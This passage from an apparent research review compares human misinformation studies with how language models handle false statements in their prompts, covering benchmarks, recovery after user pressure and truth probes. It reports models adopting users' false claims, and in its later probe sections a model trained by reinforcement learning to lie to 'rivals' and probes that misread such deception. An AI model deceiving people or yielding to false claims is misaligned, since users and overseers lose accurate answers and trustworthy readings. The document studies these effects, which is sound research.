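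Saunders and MacLeod (2002), in *New Evidence on the Suggestibility of Memory*, linked the two lines of research by having people practise recalling some details of an event before they met any false information. Misinformation misled people when it concerned related details they had not practised, which the practice should have inhibited. In this account, the practice makes the true detail temporarily hard to recall and people report the false one instead, so the misinformation does not have to suppress anything. This may explain some misinformation effects but not most of them, because many experiments, including the original stop-sign study, found an effect without selective practice beforehand. Retrieval-induced forgetting also tends to fade within a day, while people can go on repeating misinformation for much longer.

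Ayers and Reder (1998), in *A Theoretical Review of the Misinformation Effect*, propose a theory without suppression. They describe memory as a network of concepts, each with a level of activation that rises when a person encounters the concept and then decays. Just after someone reads about a screwdriver, that concept is highly active. If its link to the written account is weak, the screwdriver feels familiar and the person wrongly attributes the familiarity to the slides. The hammer remains in the network and may come back if a cue raises its activation.

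This explains why people can be confident about a false detail and still recall the true one, and it fits the source errors that Belli and colleagues measured. But such a theory can accommodate many patterns of results, depending on how fast activation decays and how strong each link is, so it is easier to fit to past experiments than to refute with new ones.

### Recovering the original memory

If an original memory returns, it was never erased, whatever the mechanism. Oeberst and Blank (2012), in *Undoing Suggestive Influence on Memory*, tried to bring original memories back after producing an ordinary misinformation effect. They told people that the account they had read contained false details, and asked them to report separately what they remembered from the event and from the account. The difference between misled and control items disappeared.

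The result is evidence that the original memory is not usually replaced, because an explanation cannot supply a detail that a person no longer has. It also suggests that much of the initial error came from how people understood the task. If they assume that the event and the account agree, they have little reason to look for two versions. But a few people may have lost the memory without it showing in the group average, and other experiments have found that errors persist after a warning. The instruction to sort memories by source may explain why the results differ.

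Jonker and colleagues achieved a similar recovery with word lists. After the usual practice, they used videos to remind one group of the context in which they had first studied the words. This group showed no significant forgetting, while a comparison group showed the usual amount. The reminder improved recall of the words that practice had harmed and did not change recall of the others. Jonker and colleagues take this as evidence against inhibition. A defender of inhibition could reply that a good enough cue can recover a memory that inhibition has weakened, but under both explanations the words were still in memory.

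In mice, researchers can label the brain cells that were active while a memory formed. These are called engram cells, because a memory's physical trace is its engram. Autore, O'Leary and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference*, labelled such cells while mice learned about objects, then gave the mice further experiences that interfered with the memory. When tested, the mice behaved as if they had forgotten, and fewer of the labelled cells became active. The mice showed the memory again when the researchers stimulated those cells with light. Exposure to similar or related surroundings could also restore it.

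The second finding is important because light is not a natural cue. Light forces the cells to fire, so it can show that the connections needed for the memory have survived, but not that the animal could ever have used them unaided. Recovery through related surroundings suggests that it could. The experiment is still very different from a witness reading a false sentence, because the interference came from new experience and not from a statement that contradicted the earlier experience.

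### Reconsolidation and the case for replacement

The best case for memories being replaced comes from research on reconsolidation. This is the idea that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, during which the brain has to store it again and may store it differently.

In *Fear Memories Require Protein Synthesis in the Amygdala for Reconsolidation After Retrieval*, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) taught rats to fear a tone. They played the tone again and then injected a drug that stops brain cells from making the proteins they need for lasting storage. On later tests, the rats showed much less fear. The same injection did not reduce fear in rats that had not just heard the tone, so the drug seemed to act on a memory that the reminder had made unstable again.

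Critics asked whether the memory was gone or only hard to retrieve, the same question that divided Loftus from her critics. Lattal and Abel (2004) found that the memory impairment such a drug caused in mice reversed with time. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, gave mice such a drug soon after they had learned to fear a place. The mice no longer showed fear there, but they froze when the researchers activated the engram cells with light. If the drug leaves a new memory in place, a rat's loss of fear after a reminder and an injection is weak evidence that the drug destroyed an old one.

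Chan and LaPaglia (2013), in *Impairing Existing Declarative Memory in Humans by Disrupting Reconsolidation*, tested whether misinformation can disrupt reconsolidation. In six experiments, people who recalled an event and then received false information about it remembered the original details less well. This worked on two-day-old memories, but only if the false information came soon after recall. Chan and LaPaglia argue that confusion about where the details came from cannot fully explain the loss, and that the memory had been rewritten.

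Recalling an event before reading misinformation also has effects that do not depend on rewriting the original memory. Gordon and Thomas (2013), in *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm*, showed 89 students an episode of a television thriller. Some took a test on it before they read a partly false summary. On the final test, students who had answered the same questions earlier gave the false detail 37% of the time, compared with 19% for students who had taken no earlier test. They also gave the correct detail less often (50% compared with 65%).

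This looks like the damage that reconsolidation predicts, but students whose first test had covered only related details, not the ones the summary later changed, gave the false answer almost as often, at 32%. In further experiments, Gordon and Thomas found that an earlier test changed how much attention people paid to details in the summary. On a recall test that let people report both versions, the original details were no less accessible. The first test had apparently helped people learn the falsehood without harming their memory of the event.

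The disagreement with Chan and LaPaglia remains open. The timing in their experiments is difficult to explain through attention alone, but their result does not prove replacement. A person might recall an event, learn something false in the same frame of mind, and later remember the false version first because both memories are linked to that context. Sederberg and colleagues (2011) used a model of this kind to explain other apparent cases of reconsolidation in people, without assuming that the original memory changed. Reconsolidation is a plausible biological mechanism for replacement, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary misinformation erases the memory of what a person saw in this way.

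### Errors that contradict general knowledge

Most misinformation experiments concern an event that people saw once, for a few seconds. A language model's knowledge of capitals is more like a person's general knowledge, which comes from many encounters over years. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) asked people to read short stories containing true and false statements about the world, and later gave them a general-knowledge test. People repeated errors from the stories, and often believed they had known these false answers before reading the stories.

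Some of those people may never have known the right answers. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) therefore asked the questions two weeks before people read the stories. Someone who had correctly named Edison as the inventor of the light bulb might then read a story that credited Franklin. On the final test, people gave answers from the stories to questions they had previously answered correctly, including those they had been most confident about. The stories misled people just as much when they had known the fact beforehand.

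This is the closest human counterpart to a model that answers "Canberra" unaided and "Sydney" after a misleading passage. The first test corresponds to asking the model without the passage. The finding also weakens the idea that false information changes people's answers only where knowledge is missing, which was central to McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation of the standard test. But it does not show that "Franklin" had replaced "Edison". People who give the wrong inventor on one occasion may well give the right one on the next, and a reader who has just seen Franklin's name can produce it quickly without searching for another.

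### Where the analogy with a language model holds

The difference between blocking and inhibition can guide tests of language models. After a passage has said that Sydney is Australia's capital, an experimenter can cue Canberra another way, for example by asking which city houses the Australian parliament. A correct answer would suggest that the passage had obstructed one path to Canberra and left others open. The objection about hidden cues also applies, because rewording the question does not make the cue independent. The passage is still in the prompt, so the model may reach its answer through "capital" and name Sydney for the parliament as well.

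Inhibition may have no counterpart in language models. In people, it is thought to be a control process that resolves competition between memories and has effects that outlast the search. Elhage and colleagues noted that some transformer components seem to remove information from the residual stream, but this does not make them a mechanism for suppressing rival memories.

The human evidence on permanent loss applies least to language models. Reconsolidation depends on recall changing the stored memory, which cannot happen in a model with fixed weights. Stimulating engram cells was informative because nobody knew whether the mouse still had the memory, but a model's fixed weights still hold its knowledge after it reads misleading context. The open question is whether the context hides or overwrites that knowledge in the model's activations, and the recovery experiments on people and mice cannot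 answer it.

Another difference is that a witness has to remember the misinformation until the test and may forget where it came from by then, whereas the model has the whole passage in its prompt when it answers, including any words that identify the source. If the model treats a user's false claim as established fact, it may have failed to use the information about the source, but it cannot have forgotten that information over time.

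The people in Fazio and colleagues' experiment repeated the stories' errors on the final test, even though they no longer had the stories in front of them. A model would not repeat a passage's errors once the passage was removed from its prompt. To make the errors last, developers would have to train the model further on the false statements, which changes its weights and could make it lose the original knowledge.

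## What models answer during and after exposure to a falsehood

The simplest evidence comes from models' answers. Researchers put a falsehood in the prompt and record what the model answers, then check whether the correct answer returns when they reword the question, start a new conversation or tell the model to ignore the falsehood.

### How often a falsehood changes the answer

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions to compare two kinds of misleading passage. One question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. A false passage gives the wrong figure for that date. A true but inapplicable passage gives the same figure but correctly attributes it to 1 January 2016. Each question has five options, including "Insufficient information", and both passages support the same wrong option.

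The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions each model got right without a passage. On average, the models switched to the planted answer in 75.38% of cases after the false passage and in 29.26% after the true but inapplicable one. OLMo-2-13B raised the second average by switching in 73% of cases, while the other five models switched in 16% to 26%.

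The inapplicable passage doesn't contradict the model's knowledge. A model that recalls the 2015 wage could treat the whole passage as true and still answer correctly. If it answers with the 2016 wage, it may have missed the difference in date or used the only figure in the prompt without recalling another. In a separate task, the models identified only 62% of these passages as inapplicable. They still chose the planted answer on 20% of the questions where they identified the mismatch.

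Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues asked 200 of the questions again with the options in three different orders, and only 62% of a model's correct answers stayed correct in all three. On the questions that passed this check, the false passage misled the models 58% of the time, compared with 71% before the check. McCloskey and Zaragoza had raised the same problem about people who never noticed the hammer.

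Larger commercial models also follow false statements. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated a single false sentence about 98 to 99% of the time. Some questions were obscure, such as who directed a little-known film, but four of the five models tested followed the falsehood at least 94% of the time even on the best-known facts. The models resisted more if they had given their own answer before reading the false sentence. Claude then followed it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, and all five models resisted more often on well-known facts. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that a single misleading sentence often steered GPT-5.4 and two open models to the wrong option on medical questions.

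### Model size and worked examples

Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models are more likely to keep to what they learned in training when the prompt contains one false statement. This advantage seems to disappear when the prompt demonstrates a false rule through examples. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark built from 3,500 pseudoscientific claims in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contains a false rule, several worked examples that follow it, and a question about the real-world answer to a new case. The wording hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, but never calls it false.

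The researchers looked at cases where a model gave either the true answer or the one that follows from the false rule, and measured the share that were true. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, this share fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%, even though accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. Among recent large models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of true answers, at 55%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 14%.

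Removing the worked examples raised the share of true answers in the Qwen3 models by about 30 points, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by less than 8. A larger model picks up patterns from examples more easily, which may cancel out its better memory for facts. Removing both the examples and the statement raised the share by 44 points, to roughly 70%. The models would therefore probably have missed many of these questions even without misleading context, so not every error involves knowledge that the model had.

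### One conversation continued in several ways

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what models answer after they have accepted a falsehood. From 1,500 factual questions, they kept for each model only those that the model answered correctly in both the original wording and an independent paraphrase. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the most questions kept, at 313.

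A scripted user then argued for a wrong answer, such as Belgrade as the city where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. The user had up to four turns:

1. contradict the model and give the planted answer
2. claim to be certain of it
3. insist that the model is still wrong
4. say that a trusted reference confirms the planted answer

The researchers stopped the conversation at the first turn in which the model explicitly gave the planted answer, then ran several independent continuations from that point. In one, they told the model to set aside the user's claims and answer again from its own knowledge. In others, they reworded the question, inserted unrelated exchanges before asking it, or offered four options to choose from. They also asked the question in a fresh conversation.

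| Model | Adopted the planted answer | Then correct with the history kept | Then correct in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93 of 97 | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 of 313 | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87 of 97 | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 of 241 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 of 287 | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 of 67 | 100.0% | 87.1% |

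Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B answered in line with the falsehood almost equally often during exposure. Afterward, with the conversation history kept, Llama answered correctly in 8% of cases and R1-Distill-Qwen in all of them. Measuring only the first rate would not have shown this difference.

The two continuations in the table also worded the question differently, which could explain part of the gap. Dutta and colleagues therefore took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in and ended every continuation with the same question. The model answered correctly in 16 of 46 with the full history, and in 42 of 46 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply, "I have noted the question." This difference is too large to be chance. The exact numbers are less certain, because an earlier run with the same full histories, under slightly different technical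 conditions, produced only 7 correct answers.

The other models showed no clear effect of this kind. Qwen 3.5 4B was correct in 27 of 31 cases with the full history and 30 with the neutral one. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was correct in 30 of 34 cases with the full history and 33 with the neutral one. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also tested six larger models through online services, which adopted the planted answer on only 4% to 22% of eligible questions. These models then answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases with the history kept, compared with 75 in a fresh conversation.

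A model that fails to recover may abstain or hedge instead of repeating the falsehood. In the earlier run, which covered 126 saved conversations from five models, models given the full history answered correctly 68 times, repeated the planted answer 20 times, abstained or hedged 36 times, and gave some other answer twice. When asked again about the archduke, Llama 3.2 3B mentioned Sarajevo, the correct city, but would not commit to it, which counted as a failure under the strict grading. The 8% figure therefore understates how often models mentioned the correct answer.

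The saved history also contains the model's own correct first answer, so a model told to set aside the user's claims may copy that answer instead of recalling it from its weights. The near-perfect recovery of some Qwen models is therefore weaker evidence of recall than it first appears. Having the first answer in the prompt did not seem to help Llama 3.2 3B. With only the question and its own correct reply in the history, it was correct in 32 of 46 cases, compared with 41 in a fresh conversation, though this difference was also not significant after correction.

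### Why recovery in a fresh conversation is expected

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) compared models' answers with and without false statements in the prompt. Accuracy was lower with the false statements, and the paper concluded that they can "significantly modify the inherent world knowledge" of a model. The drop in accuracy cannot show this, because a prompt does not change the model's weights.

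For the same reason, a correct answer in a fresh conversation is little evidence of what the falsehood did. Override, blocked recall and overwriting all predict a correct answer, because without the falsehood the model repeats much the same computation that produced its original answer. The fresh conversation mainly confirms that the model can still answer the question.

Some failures in fresh conversations come from small changes in wording, and some come from the grading. In three of R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's eight failures, the model gave the right answer inside a sentence, but the grader accepted only the name by itself.

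A correct answer is more informative when the prompt still contains the falsehood but not the correct answer. The model must then have recalled the answer from its weights, so the falsehood doesn't prevent recall under every wording. This doesn't settle what happened when the model gave the wrong answer, since recall may have failed at first and then succeeded with a better cue.

### Recovery with the falsehood still in the prompt

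The Qwen3-14B result from Fouilhé and colleagues, in which a sentence beginning "Of course" led the model to give the true capital again, meets both conditions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* used a plainer instruction. When told to answer only from the document, models gave the planted answer nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same false sentence still present, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. This second instruction resembles the one Oeberst and Blank gave people, to report the event and the account separately. However, a model that stops giving the planted answer has not always recalled the right one.

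*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added misinformation to questions that models could otherwise answer, and told the models to correct any misinformation in the prompt. In one analysis, this instruction raised the rate of attempted corrections from 2.25% to 51.5%. But the models made a wrong correction in 47.75% of all cases and a correct one in only 3.75%, up from 1.25% without the instruction, and their overall accuracy fell. If the misinformation blocked recall, we would expect models to replace one wrong answer with another, as they did here. However, the smallest models did worst, and they may also have misunderstood the instruction.

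In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) examined whether models return to normal after a user withdraws a false claim. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. In each conversation, a user argued for one wrong option with growing insistence, and Shnaidman measured the probability the model gave that option before the pressure, during it, and after various attempts to undo its effect.

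Results varied widely. On one question set, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the planted option an average probability of 0.09 without pressure, 0.93 under pressure and 0.73 after the user asked it to ignore the earlier claims. On the other set, the averages for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.10, 0.93 and 0.11, so it returned almost to its starting point even though every false claim was still in the conversation.

Removing the false claims from the conversation restored normal behaviour in all 14 combinations. Asking the model to check its answer did so in three, while asking it to ignore the claims and having the user admit the mistake each did so in two. These counts understate recovery because Shnaidman required several measures, including accuracy and the spread of probability over the options, to return close to their original values. When asked to ignore the claims, the models still chose the planted option about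 41% of the time on average.

In the five combinations with the most persistent errors, the planted option's probability was 0.46 above normal when the full history was present. Deleting the most insistent turn lowered the excess to 0.41, deleting the next one as well lowered it to 0.28, and deleting all of them removed it. The false claims evidently keep affecting each new answer as long as they remain in the context. This could happen under override, blocked recall or overwriting.

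How the prompt presents the falsehood also affects the model's answer. Shnaidman found that mentioning the wrong answer had a much smaller effect than having a user argue for it. Dutta and colleagues edited 167 saved conversations so that the planted answer appeared only as an unverified quotation. Models gave the planted answer in 13 cases, compared with 70 when the history asserted it. The answer was in the prompt both times, so its presence alone does not usually prevent a model from answering correctly.

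### What a first letter can recover

A cue can also help a model give an answer it had failed to give. Xia and colleagues tested this with six models and 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese. They counted a word as a failure only if the model never produced it in 21 attempts. They then let the model try again with no help, the correct first letter, or a wrong first letter.

In English, retries without help produced the word 11.2% of the time. The rate was 61.6% with the correct letter, a gain of 50.3 points before rounding, and 4.8% with a wrong letter. In Chinese, where the cue was the first character, the gain was 29.8 points.

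Even a hint as small as a wrong first letter, which supports no particular false answer, more than halved the rate at which the models found the word. The models may still have had access to the word, since a model that follows the hint will reject the correct word for not starting with that letter.

The correct first letter also narrows the choice of words, so Xia and colleagues checked how often a letter cue alone would lead a model to a word. Given the first letter of an invented word, the models never produced that word in 1,600 English attempts. Given the first letter of a real word that did not match the definition, they produced that word on some items, but they produced the correct word two to three times as often when given its letter. So the letter mainly helps the models produce words they already know, whether they retrieve the word directly or search for one that fits.

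This makes the test promising for misleading context, which the study did not include. An experimenter could leave "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in the prompt and add that the true capital begins with C. But the method may not work for such facts. When Xia and colleagues tried the same procedure on 300 facts that were not about word meanings, the cue recovered only 2% of the missing answers.

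### Earlier and later statements in one prompt

A related group of experiments sets statements in the prompt against each other, rather than against knowledge in the weights as in the experiments so far. Psychologists call it retroactive interference when later material disrupts memory for earlier material, and proactive interference when the reverse happens. The misinformation effect in people is usually retroactive, because the false account comes after the event.

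In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models prompts that assigned a value to each of 46 categories and then repeatedly changed it. For example, "visual art" might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The models then had to name either the first or the most recent value for each category. With three values per category, accuracy was about 94% on both tasks. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the most recent.

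Every model recalled the first value more accurately than the most recent one, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget more of the earlier material. Models that failed to give the first value most often returned nothing, while wrong answers for the latest value were usually older values from the same category. They almost never invented a value.

The earlier *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) found that accuracy on the most recent value falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of values before it. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports another effect also seen in people. Models recognise a studied fact less accurately when its parts also occur in many other studied facts.

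All the values are still in the prompt when the model answers, so these errors cannot come from lost text. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the correct value is available but not accessible. The results may help explain why a user's retraction often fails, since it competes with several earlier statements. A retraction can also have too much effect. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that when a user withdraws one piece of evidence for a correct answer, models often drop the answer even though other evidence in the prompt still supports it.

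Wang, Chu and colleagues found a similar advantage for the first statement when they gave models both a true and a false passage. The models chose the planted answer 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% when the true passage did. Order seems to affect people differently, since Wiechert and colleagues found no misinformation effect in people who encountered the false version before the true one. But the models' prompts put both passages after the question, and the first passage may have had more influence because it was closer to the question.

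### A modified test for language models

Most of these experiments let the model give the planted answer, as the standard test did with people. Nobody appears to have published a modified test for language models, in which the planted answer is left out of the options after the misleading context.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports the most closely related experiment. In questions that models had answered wrongly, it replaced the option they had chosen with meaningless tokens. The models then picked the correct option in 30.9% to 58.0% of cases. The experiment involved ordinary mistakes rather than misleading context, but it shows that removing a favoured wrong answer can reveal knowledge of the correct one.

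A proper version would start with a multiple-choice question that the model reliably answers correctly, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. The experimenter would add the passage about Sydney and confirm that the model now chooses Sydney. In a separate run, the experimenter would keep the passage in the prompt but remove Sydney from the options.

Let *h* be the share of questions on which the correct answer is still accessible. On the rest, suppose that the model guesses evenly among the three remaining options. Then

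accuracy = *h* + (1 − *h*)/3

*h* is 0.7 if the model gets 80% right and zero if it gets 33% right. As a control, the model chooses from the same three options without the passage. If it scores 98% there, *h* is 0.97, and the passage has made the answer inaccessible on about 27% of the questions.

The test is easier to run on models than on people because the experimenter can use thousands of questions and ask each one with and without the passage. With three options, lucky guesses also hide less of the loss than they did with two. Existing data can't replace this test. In the experiment by Wang, Chu and colleagues, about 73% of the answers that avoided the planted option after a false passage were correct, but these probably came from the questions the models knew best.

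Models may not guess evenly among the options. A model that cannot recall Canberra might choose Melbourne because it resembles Sydney, which would push accuracy below a third, or it might rule out Perth and guess between the other two cities. In another part of their study, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word in a set of four options with a wrong word that roughly fitted the definition. The models chose that word in 28% to 41% of cases, often well above the 25% expected from even guessing. The position of the correct option can also affect accuracy. When Dutta and colleagues reordered the same four options, Llama 3.2 3B picked the correct one 4 times out of 24 when it came first and 11 times when it came last. An experimenter would have to rotate the options and estimate the guessing rate from questions that the model cannot answer.

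The model might also refuse to choose, or answer "Sydney" even though it is not on the list. Forcing it to pick a letter prevents both but hides the refusals. Adding a "none of these" option changes the formula.

The options are also cues. Seeing "Canberra" may prompt the model to recall a fact that it did not recall when it answered "Sydney", so a high score shows that the answer is accessible with help, which is compatible with override, blocked recall and overwriting. An open question that rules out Sydney without naming another city would give less help, as recall tests did for people. A score near chance with these options would count against override, because a model that still had Canberra available but answered Sydney should choose Canberra once Sydney is removed. It would not show whether the model had failed to recall Canberra or had recalled it and then replaced it.

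## What probes read in a model that has been given a falsehood

Researchers have often trained a probe on true and false statements, frozen it, and applied it to a model that has just read something false. In several experiments, the probe classified false answers as true.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked these readings in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used generic yes/no questions unrelated to the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and yes/no questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The factual answer was "yes" as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by detecting one of the words.

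The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. The probe's score, φ, measures how closely those activations resemble the ones for factual answers. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

If the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1 on the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means the probe tends to rank the wrong answers higher.

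In the first test, a user told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two scripted examples followed. A probe trained without this prompt separated the answers cleanly at the start, less well after the instruction, and the wrong way round after the examples. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, but it was following an instruction, so there is no reason to think it had lost the facts. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one.

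They therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to pick out the factual answer under either instruction. Then they replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At the end of both, the second probe still ranked the answers to generic questions correctly, but on the conversation's own topic the margin had turned negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

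| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The readings also reversed when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe worked reliably and lasted through the later ones. If the conversation had caused overwriting, the probe might have favoured the factual answer in the middle layers and the false one afterwards, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against overwriting, because the researchers supplied both answers, so the model did not have to recall either.

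### The role-play interpretation

In another test, Gemma processed a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin also moved back towards the factual answers, though not above zero, when the chakras conversation was extended with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions on that topic barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect. It seems to matter that the model appears to have made the false claims itself, since their presence in the prompt does not explain the reversals.

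Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, meaning that the activations adapt to the part the conversation gives the model, without any deeper change in its knowledge. The swings during the argument fit this interpretation well. But it doesn't settle whether a model playing a believer in chakras recalls the scientific answer and gives it little weight, or never recalls it.

The researchers tested only a few conversations, since each needed its own set of questions. The right answers about consciousness are also open to dispute, which is partly why they added the chakras conversation. Because they read the activations after the answer, they could not show that those activations cause the model's answers, and asking the question may have changed the role the model was playing. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed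 little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too inaccurately to be used in the other tests.

### What an inverted reading proves

Suppose that a frozen probe picks the true answer to only 5% of yes/no questions after a misleading conversation. If the activations held nothing that separated true answers from false ones, the probe would score about 50%. A score of 5% means that the information has survived but the probe's readings have reversed, so flipping them would give the true answer 95% of the time.

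Knowing when to reverse a probe's reading is difficult. In Gemma, the readings flipped for questions about the conversation's topic but not for generic questions, so reversing all of them would have introduced new errors on the generic questions.

An inverted probe reading can also come from the misleading text rather than from knowledge the model has recalled. If the text always supports the false answer to a yes/no question, the true answer is always the other one. A probe that detects which answer the text supports will then be wrong almost every time, and right almost every time once reversed, even if the text has blocked the model from recalling anything from its weights.

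Reversing a probe that always picks a wrong answer identifies the right one only when there are two possible answers. If a probe choosing among four cities always picks Sydney after the false passage about Australia, reversing it rules out Sydney but leaves Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, and a random choice among these is right a third of the time. Identifying one of four equally likely answers takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and ruling one out supplies only log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.4 bits. The same limit applies to Kumarappan and Mujoo's four-option questions.

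A probe's scores for every option can reveal more than its top choice alone. The experimenter can drop Sydney, the false answer given to the model, and check whether Canberra scores higher than Melbourne and Perth. If the correct answer scores highest on far more than a third of questions, the activations favour it over the remaining wrong answers. This applies the logic of McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test to activations.

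### Truth and the expected answer

A frozen probe can invert because its training examples never distinguished the truth from the answer the model was expected to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one.

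With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one. With a rival, they are always opposites. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random trial with value 1 above a random trial with value 0. A score of 0.5 is chance. It follows from the labels alone that, on rival trials,

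AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 at reading the true value on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value could therefore still be read from the last layer, although the first probe's failure could have suggested that the model had stopped representing it.

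The same problem can affect a probe that researchers retrain for each prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on the ally trials for each version scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while a single frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on the ally trials, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the frozen one scored 0.986.

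So retraining a probe helps reliably only if the new examples include cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. Freezing the probe is not always safer. In another comparison, a probe trained on the original game and then frozen fell to 0.282 when the model had to compute the value itself, while a retrained probe reached 1.000.

In the main experiments the prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have been reading a copy of it. Another version tested this by making the model work out the value, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into 0 or 1. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. However, the model still did not need to recall a fact from its weights, and nobody had given it false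 information. Training on both kinds of trial also gave the probe about twice as many examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) applies a similar test to facts about the world. It asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the model is expected to make false statements. Probes trained on one type of truth worked on other types but did poorly on these statements and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the probes were trained to predict the answer that the model was instructed to give. When such a probe's reading flips, the expected answer has changed, but the true answer may be readable elsewhere.

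### A test that would reveal the correct answer

To test whether a model still encodes "Canberra" after reading a false passage, researchers would need to refit the probe on misleading prompts labelled with the true answer, using activations from just before the model answers. They would also have to prevent the probe from finding the true answer in some other way.

Researchers should test the probe on questions it was not trained on, preferably about new topics. A probe trained on many prompts about Australia with the label "Canberra" can learn to associate the two. It could then predict the right label even if the model had recalled nothing.

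The researchers should choose the planted answers at random. If they always plant the most tempting wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, the probe can learn which kind of option tends to be correct. Some training passages should also support the true answer, since otherwise the probe can learn to reject whatever the passage supports. Even with these precautions, a probe that only rules out the planted answer and guesses among the other three would be right a third of the time on four-option questions with misleading passages, so the baseline is one third.

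Other controls would check what the probe has learned. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new questions. A stricter control is to test the probe on questions that the model cannot answer even without the passage. If the probe does as well on these as on questions the model can answer, it is probably picking the most plausible option rather than detecting an answer the model has recalled. Testing the probe on the original questions without any passage would show how well it can do at best.

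Suppose the refitted probe finds the true answer on 90% of questions without a passage and on 85% with a misleading one. Most of the recalled answers would then still be in the activations, which would be evidence against the passage blocking recall and, if the probe read late layers, against it overwriting the answers. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the answer might remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Jayabahu's experiment has several of these features, but it tests information given in the prompt, not knowledge stored in the weights.

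### Why earlier falsehoods affect truth readings

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. A model can then predict more false claims after text that calls the moon landing a hoax.

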